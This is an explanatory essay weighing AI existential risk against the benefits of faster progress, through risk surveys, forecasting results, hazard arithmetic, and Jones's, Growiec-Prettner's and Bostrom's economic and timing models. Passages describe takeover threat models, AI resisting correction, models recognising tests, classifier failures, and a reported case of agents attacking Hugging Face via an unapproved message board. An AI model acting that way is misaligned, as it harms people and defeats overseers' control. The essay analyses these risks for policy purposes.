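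Climate change is a weaker reason for haste than disease. If an AI discovery ended all CO₂ emissions from burning fuel, about 35 Gt a year, on the day it arrived, each year of delay would add about 0.016°C of warming. Real inventions would spread over decades, and if the delay only pushed that process back, each year would add at most about the same amount. Extra warming does kill people, and the harm could be larger if it pushed an ice sheet or a forest past a point of no return. But governments can cut emissions in the meantime with existing technology, while a patient with an incurable disease has no such alternative.

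## How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to near certainty. There are no past cases to check them against. Some come from surveys, some from people with good forecasting records, and others from breaking the problem into steps and guessing the probability of each. The estimates also cover different disasters and different periods, which explains some of the disagreement but far from all of it.

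### Routes to catastrophe

Most of the estimates concern loss of control, in which a misaligned AI system gains more power than people can take back. It is hard to say when such a takeover would become irreversible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest several possible markers. An early one is when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. A late one is a billion deaths, though governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then.

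People could also misuse AI, for example to engineer a pandemic, because the same biological ability that helps design a vaccine also helps make a virus more infectious. AI companies therefore rely heavily on classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Classifiers can fail for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, so misuse adds more to the risk of mass death than to the risk of extinction.

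War could also cause a catastrophe, even before anyone has built superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a contest between the United States and China might lead to war. AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee nuclear retaliation, so a state falling behind might strike while it still could. Both sides might expect to win, because they cannot count each other's AI capabilities the way they count missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quicker to launch their own weapons. If one side won the race without a war, it might hold power permanently. Racing also tempts everyone to skimp on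 safety, which makes loss of control more likely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most cited figures come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% of those they reached replied, 2,778 in all. They asked one group how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group, chosen at random, how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Jones notes that the means were above 10% because a minority gave very high numbers.

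The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning control probably made respondents think of a particular scenario, which made extinction seem more plausible. Wording had an even larger effect on the dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace's team asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

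The low response rate adds uncertainty. If the people who answered put the risk at 16% on average, and those who didn't would have said 1%, the average for the whole field would be about 3%. The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers were less likely to answer because they were more tired of being asked.

A smaller 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, by Severin Field, helps explain the disagreement. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain power and prevent its own shutdown. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such arguments. Some may be complacent because they have never encountered them, but people who find a subject unconvincing also have little reason to read about it.

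Some researchers have become much more worried this autumn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. This warning is about how soon a takeover could happen and does not include a probability.

### Forecasting tournaments and historical comparisons

People who do well at forecasting elections and wars put the chance of an AI catastrophe much lower than AI researchers do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts spent months comparing arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

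A later project studied why such groups disagree by having people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it discuss the question at length. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of mind. The two medians still differed by a factor of about 170, down from 250, even though the groups had come to know each other's arguments well.

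Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. If their low estimates of risk depend on slow progress, those estimates should now be higher. But someone who expected powerful AI and thought people would control it has less reason to raise theirs.

Another way to estimate the risk is to look at how often similar events have happened in the past. The set of past events used for comparison is called a reference class. For AI, it might be the extinction of species, the arrival of more capable competitors, or earlier technologies that people feared. Freitas Groff (2023) found that, depending on the reference class, the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the chance of AI controlling the resources that people control now ranged from 5% to 60%. History therefore gives some reason for concern, but we can't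 tell from it which reference class is right.

### From a monthly hazard to a total probability

Some proposals for regulation express risk as a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of a catastrophe within n months is

1 − e^(−h × n), where e is about 2.718.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which produces a risk of about 11% over a year. The total is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe that has already happened can't happen again. Small hazards become large if they last:

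| Monthly hazard | Over 1 year | Over 18 months | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 16% | 70% |
| 7.7% | 60% | 75% | Over 99% |

The 75% in the bottom row comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues suppose that a "takeoff" from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats the best experts at virtually every intellectual task would take 18 months at full speed. They also suppose that independent assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%, and that regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They chose these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan uses the 75% in an economic model, but describes such inputs as the group's judgements.

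Lifland and colleagues estimate that the regulated scenario amounts to a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Together, that is 3% a month, or 40% over 17 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same limit would allow a 59% risk. The total risk therefore depends on how long the dangerous period lasts as well as on the monthly limit. Lifland and colleagues call the limit "enormously high". US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly risk.

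The source of the hazard also matters. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. State hazard builds up with time, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances. If a takeoff took twice as long at every level of capability and nobody used the extra time to improve safety, the original 75% risk would stay the same if it were all step hazard, but rise to 94% if it were all state hazard. Slowing down lowers the risk only if safety progress more than makes up for the extra exposure.

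### Evidence from current systems

Companies now publish assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It says this could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

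METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since it relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

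This is good evidence that Anthropic's models from July could not easily have caused a catastrophe. It is weak evidence about their successors, because a model that is safe only for lack of capability becomes less safe as it improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review for which Anthropic shared much more of its private data, again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But it concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which suggests that this limitation could matter soon.

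Also in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days, coordinating on an unapproved message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack makes it harder to argue that AI systems will cause trouble only in contrived tests. It doesn't show how likely extinction is, which also depends on how much more capable such agents become and whether developers learn to prevent or contain the behaviour.

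### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. Rendall and colleagues say the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* may be one of the strongest statements of this view. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that research runs into bottlenecks, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do. If AI improves gradually, people have time to notice dangerous behaviour and respond.

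Part of this objection has lost force in 2026, as AI has taken over much of the work of building its successors. But faster research need not lead to an explosion in capabilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up gains in capabilities or create severe risks. It still recommends that governments prepare.

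Sceptics also point out that a takeover requires many things to go wrong. Someone has to build a powerful enough system, its aims have to be badly wrong, the developers have to miss this or release it anyway, and every attempt to stop it has to fail. Each added condition makes a takeover less likely. The usual reply is that the conditions are linked, because a system capable enough to take over would also be better at hiding its aims and defeating attempts to stop it. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as a slow handover of power that nobody resists.

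### Why the estimates differ so much

A 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how modest disagreements add up. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The table sets Carlsmith's figures beside two invented sets, one for a sceptic who thinks every step half as likely and one for a pessimist:

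| Step | Sceptic | Carlsmith | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts is feasible | 32.5% | 65% | 95% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 32.5% | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 20% | 40% | 95% |
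| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 47.5% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 0.08% | 5% | 73% |

The pessimist's total is about 900 times the sceptic's, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on a single step. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. By 2026 hardly anyone would use the sceptic's figures for the first two steps, but raising both to 100% would only increase the sceptic's total to about 0.6%. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about alignment and whether people could regain control, and AI's recent successes in mathematics are little evidence about either.

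Some of the differences between estimates also come from definitions. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover but a 46% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. If both numbers were labelled "risk from AI", a reader might think they came from people who disagreed.

### Using the estimates in a calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but a forecaster of human extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted theory to work from. They are right that a figure such as 5% is far less reliable than an insurer's estimate. But a government that ignores the risk for lack of a reliable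 estimate is acting as if the probability were close to zero, and that assumption is no better supported.

An estimate also has to cover the same futures as the calculation that uses it. Carlsmith's 5% is an average over all futures, including those in which nobody builds powerful AI. Carlsmith gives a 52% chance that people will be able to build it and have strong incentives to, and in that case the risk is about 10%. The 10% figure is closer to what Bostrom's go/no-go model needs, though it still counts outcomes with survivors.

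The method of combining several people's estimates also matters, because the median does not depend on how high the highest answers are, while the average depends heavily on them. Giving the sceptics in the forecasting project 90% of the weight and the concerned group 10% would still produce an average of 2.1%, about 18 times the sceptics' own estimate. To use the sceptics' number, one would have to be almost sure that the concerned group is wrong. Jones avoids choosing among the experts by assuming a risk of 1%, with a range from 0% to 2%. These figures are well below the survey's medians, so his conclusions do not rely on an alarming forecast.

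How much the uncertainty matters depends on the risk cutoff. Bostrom's simplest model has a cutoff of 97%, which is above every estimate here except those of people who think extinction is nearly certain. In the earlier example of a technology that would save 100 million lives, the cutoff was 1.2%, which falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In that case, the decision depends on which group one believes, unless one uses a decision rule that doesn't need a single probability.

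## How much risk the benefits could justify

Bostrom's go/no-go model has a risk cutoff of 97% because it counts every extra year of life at full value. Economists more often start from income, and an extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version Jones, 2024), Jones works out how much extinction risk a society should accept for much faster growth, and how the answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. He warns in SIEPR's article that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

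### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. Society chooses only the number of years, T, for which to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same higher amount for ever. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ × e^(gT).

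The first term is the chance of survival, c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consumption c. Death counts as zero utility. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to utility. Society should continue until the cost equals the gain, which happens when

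u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from the usual value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but the rule that growth must be at least six times the yearly risk works for any figures. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% risk a month for each company comes to about 12% a year. Growth would have to exceed 70% a year to justify that risk from even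 one company.

How long to run the AI also depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

He measures consumption so that today's level is 1, and sets the constant ū so that a year of life is worth 6 today. At γ = 1 the value of a year of life is then 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. At γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after a rise of only 57%. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the results are:

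| Risk aversion (γ) | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The result in the first row surprised Jones, but it is very sensitive to the yearly risk. At γ = 1, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, but no chance if it is 2%. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

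### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.9 at ten times today's consumption and 6.99 at a hundred times, and it cannot exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now. Even if the alternative were no growth at all, that improvement would not justify a risk above one in seven.

At γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, because every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same 2.3 units. Any risk short of certain extinction is then worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists assume a γ above 1.

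The ceiling also makes the speed of growth nearly irrelevant. If AI raised the growth rate in the first model from 10% to 30%, with the yearly risk still at 1%, the total risk worth accepting would rise only from 4.4% to 4.8% at γ = 2, but from 33% to 55% at γ = 1.

Economists estimate γ from choices such as how much people work and save. Those choices involve incomes people might plausibly have, so they are weak evidence about life at a hundred times today's income. Growth also brings new goods. A millionaire in 1870 could not buy antibiotics, so a curve that describes the value of extra money may understate the value of new inventions. Many of the inventions people would want most are medical, and Jones's second model treats those separately.

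### What longer lives change

Here society decides once, either to launch the AI for good or never to launch it. The launch carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and everyone has a 1% yearly chance of death, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, total welfare for γ above 1 is

U = ū/r − 1/((γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1) × g)).

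The rate r is the death rate plus a 1% discount rate, which already allows for births. The risk cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of U without AI to U with AI.

At γ = 2, U without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10% growth it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, r falls from 2% to 1.5%, U rises to 458 and the cutoff is 29%. Jones gives these cutoffs:

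| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Medicine accounts for nearly all of the 29% cutoff at γ = 2. If mortality halved but growth stayed at 2%, the cutoff would be 25.8%. The extra growth adds only about three percentage points.

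Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, whereas wealth can only improve each year up to the ceiling. If medicine cut the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes from 1% to 0.5%, while AI added a lasting extinction risk of 0.5% a year, each person's yearly chance of dying would still be 1%. Lowering r from 2% to 1.5% gives people a third more discounted years, which is worth a 25% extinction risk even if extra wealth is worth nothing.

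In this model, if γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth cannot justify a 10% risk of extinction, but a large enough medical gain could. The argument for launching the dangerous AI then depends on whether it is the only way to get that gain. If narrow medical tools halved mortality anyway, U without the dangerous AI would rise from 325 to 438, and the cutoff risk for launching it would fall from 29% to 4.3%.

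Halving mortality is also a much larger change in Jones's model than in reality. The model gives everyone the same chance of death at every age, so halving it adds a century of life expectancy. In reality, an adult's yearly chance of death roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would postpone death by about eight years. With a life expectancy of 108 instead of 200, the cutoff at γ = 2 is about 8.5%. Reaching 29% would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing, which Bostrom's argument also depends on.

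### Whether extinction is just many deaths

Jones acknowledges that his models treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and modeling it that way would lower the cutoffs. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain one reason for the difference: families can make up for individual deaths by having children, but they can't do this after extinction.

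In the model, a purely selfish person discounts the future by the yearly chance of dying plus the yearly chance of extinction. If each is 1%, the discount rate is about 2%. Someone who cares equally about descendants subtracts the birth rate from that total. When births just replace deaths, the birth rate cancels ordinary mortality, leaving only the 1% extinction risk.

Jones's medical result assumes a fixed birth rate, so halving mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If people had fewer children and population growth stayed the same, r would remain at 2% and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. Jones answers this concern with an example in which the number of births each year is fixed, but there too the gain comes from having more people alive at once. The 29% cutoff still holds without population growth if one counts only the interests of people now alive, because the formula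 is identical for a person who discounts the future at 1% and has a 1% yearly chance of death.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how additional people are valued. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year and delivered unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk would be 52% when every additional person counts equally, but 36% or 8% under two rules that give additional people less and less weight.

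The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. Adding a 1% yearly extinction risk to a 3% discount rate cuts the present value of a benefit 50 years away by almost two-fifths. The effect is strong for precautions whose benefits come in the distant future, but it gives people little reason to neglect a danger expected within a few years.

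### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when society switches the AI off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead assumes that the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, 10% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from 31% to 14%.

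The alternative to AI is better than Jones assumed, and extinction would destroy a richer future. These two changes to his model are sometimes enough to rule AI out. At γ = 2 with a 4% discount rate, for example, even the short period of AI use that was worthwhile in Jones's model no longer is.

Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%.

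If society can choose the length of the pause, and each year of it cuts the risk by about a tenth, a 5-year pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In the original post, no pause was worthwhile at higher levels of risk aversion. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had stopped at the best option near the start of its search and missed better ones further away. The new code does find worthwhile pauses, apparently in those same cases, so the original post is not good evidence that risk-averse people should press ahead without a pause.

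### Why Growiec and Prettner accept far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set much stricter limits on acceptable risk. They assume that very fast growth requires AI to take over the main economic and political decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. This can lead to catastrophe if the AI has the wrong aims from the start, or if it starts with good aims but resists correction when circumstances change. Including both cases lets them study immediate disasters and ones that happen decades after launch.

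The table shows the highest risk that a planner acting for everyone should accept if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%. Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 1.5 realistic.

| Type of danger | Limit at γ = 1 | Limit at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, one-time extinction risk | 45% | 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 42 years | No sooner than 196 years |
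| Chance of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk | Even certainty is acceptable | 1.2% |
| Yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a maximum | Maximum of 1.7% a year | Maximum of 0.009% a year |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same loss today, so the limit rises from 0.28% to 1.2%.

The gap between the two columns is far wider than anything in Jones's results, mainly because of how the two models value a year of life. Jones sets that value from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead give life zero utility at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Using their growth and discount rates in Jones's model makes the difference clear:

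| γ | Year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At γ = 1.5 and consumption of $40,000, a year of life is worth about $17 million in the model, more than US agencies' figure for a whole life. The 0.28% limit is therefore far stricter than people's ordinary choices about safety would support. One could still defend a strict limit by arguing that extinction is much worse than the sum of individual deaths, but that argument would need its own justification.

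The strict limit also excludes medical benefits. If one percentage point of the 3% discount rate reflects ordinary mortality and AI halves that mortality, the cutoff at γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with a year of life valued at $17 million. This supports Jones's claim that longer lives matter far more than wealth in such models.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at γ = 1, the planner would have people give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. The figure therefore reflects how much a safe and extremely rich future is worth, and is a poor guide to what people could afford to pay today.

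Growiec and Prettner advise caution about all their results, because γ describes how people spread consumption over time and may not describe how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. The same caution applies to Jones's results, which use one number for both purposes.

### Changing the other assumptions

Several other assumptions move Jones's cutoffs substantially. The table applies each change separately to his second model at γ = 2:

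| Assumption | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with 10% growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's original | 4.9% | 29% |
| AI leaves a lasting extinction risk of 0.1% a year | About 0% | 24% |
| Only half of the population gets the benefits | 2.5% | 17% |
| Half of all failures leave people no worse off than without AI | 9% | 45% |
| Failure is as bad as the future without AI is good | 2.5% | 17% |

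A single risk at launch can represent the step hazard in Gan's model, but not state hazard, which lasts as long as the system is running. A continuing risk of 0.1% a year would cancel the whole benefit of 10% growth, even if the launch carried no risk.

There will also be more than one launch. If society accepted a 29% risk three times, because each new system was expected to bring another gain as large as the one in Jones's model, the total chance of extinction would be 64%. A cutoff for one decision is therefore a poor rule for approving a series of systems.

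Jones assumes that everyone has the same consumption and gets the same improvement in health. If only half of the population benefits while everyone bears the danger, the cutoffs fall by roughly half. His formula also doesn't work for people much poorer than the average American. At γ = 2, it assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which would mean that billions of people have lives worse than death. His cutoffs can therefore describe choices in a rich country, but they don't apply to the whole world.

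Setting the utility of death at zero does not in itself affect the choice, which depends only on the gap between life and death. The assumption that every failure means death matters more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. In the case without medical gains, people could accept roughly twice the chance of failure if half of all failures were harmless. But as with Bostrom's threshold, the acceptable chance falls if failure leaves people alive in misery.

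Finally, an AI can pass Jones's test and still be worth postponing, because the test doesn't include the option to wait. Jones notes that delay may be best if safety work can lower the risk, and he modelled spending on such work in his 2025 paper. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality, and the risk is 20% now, which is below the 29% cutoff. Launching immediately would raise expected welfare by about 13% compared with never launching. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%, waiting and then launching would raise expected welfare by about 21%.

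## How long a delay is worth, and how much to spend on safety

Waiting gives safety work time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best launch date therefore depends on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast people die.

### When to stop waiting

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighed the danger of a world without superintelligence, which builds up every year, against the one-off danger of launching it. The same reasoning works for one person's chance of survival. Bostrom cites the paper among the forerunners of his own models.

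Let m be background mortality, p the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and s the yearly rate at which safety progress lowers p. A person alive today benefits only by living until the launch and surviving it. For a launch in t years, the probability of both is

e^(−m × t) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of s × p. It also exposes the person to a yearly chance m of dying first. That death costs them the benefits only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m × (1 − p). Waiting pays as long as s × p is larger than m × (1 − p), and the two are equal when

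p = m/(m + s).

Suppose m is 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's models, and the starting risk is 50%. If s is 10%, people should launch when the risk reaches 2.5/12.5, or 20%. The risk takes ln(50/20)/0.10, or about 9 years, to fall that far. Other rates of safety progress give these results:

| Safety progress (s) | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
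|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

This simplification gives no value to the years people live before the launch and treats mortality and the rate of safety progress as constant.

The worthwhile delay is longest, at a little over nine years, when safety work reduces the risk at a rate of about 8% a year. It is shorter when progress is much slower or much faster. At 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while ordinary deaths reduce people's chance of benefiting by about 1.25 points. At 100%, safety work removes nearly all the risk within three years, so there is little reason to wait longer.

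A lower starting risk makes waiting harder to justify. At a starting risk of 10%, a figure many experts give, waiting is worthwhile only if s is above 22.5%. If s is 50%, the best wait is about 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If safety research is that productive, his proposal makes sense even for people who care only about their own survival.

The choice of m matters just as much. If m is 0.8%, the world's actual death rate, and s is 10%, the best wait from a 50% starting risk is 19 years instead of 9. People alive today will age during the wait and their death rate will rise, so the best wait is between 9 and 19 years. For someone who cares more about humanity's survival than their own, m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, as in Binder's model. If that chance is 0.1%, the best wait is 39 years, when the risk will have fallen to 1%.

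### Bostrom's fuller models

Bostrom's first timing model also counts the years people live before the launch, and it sets life after a successful launch at 1,400 years. These changes make little difference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk halves each year, it is 3.9 years. (Halving is faster than the 50% row above, where the risk falls by 39% in a year because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking amount.)

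He then adds other considerations one at a time. With the risk falling by a tenth each year, Bostrom gets these waits:

| What the model counts | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
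| Also, each extra year is worth less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life but hardly changes the harm of dying soon. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, since every year of delay postpones it. But if that life is good enough, discounting shortens the wait too, because it makes people more impatient to reach it. When life after launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

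If the risk is high enough, launching immediately is not justified, however much life would improve afterwards. With a 3% discount rate, people offered an infinitely good life should still wait until the risk falls to about 34%, because they have to survive to enjoy it.

The last row uses a risk aversion of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value length of life. This figure applies to years of life rather than money, so it isn't comparable with the values of γ in Jones's models. At 0.26, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them.

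Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This holds up well when safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, but badly when progress is slow. In the first case, starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is roughly 7 to 11 years in every version of the model. At 1% a year, the best waits in the four versions are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years. With no safety progress at all, the best choice in the version that only adds discounting is never to launch. When safety research achieves little, the answer depends mostly on how people value the distant future.

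The models also recommend launching while the risk is still high. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *The go/no-go model* gives the example of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. Bostrom's first timing model recommends launching when the risk has fallen to 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4%, but life expectancy would fall to about 410 years, because seven in ten of the people alive today would die during the wait. Someone who still prefers the 50-year wait must care about something the model leaves out, such as humanity's survival.

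### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

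One of his scenarios starts when the system is ready but nobody has deployed it. If the risk at that moment is 50%, his assumptions imply the following path:

| Phase of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | Unlimited | 2% | 17% after ten more years |

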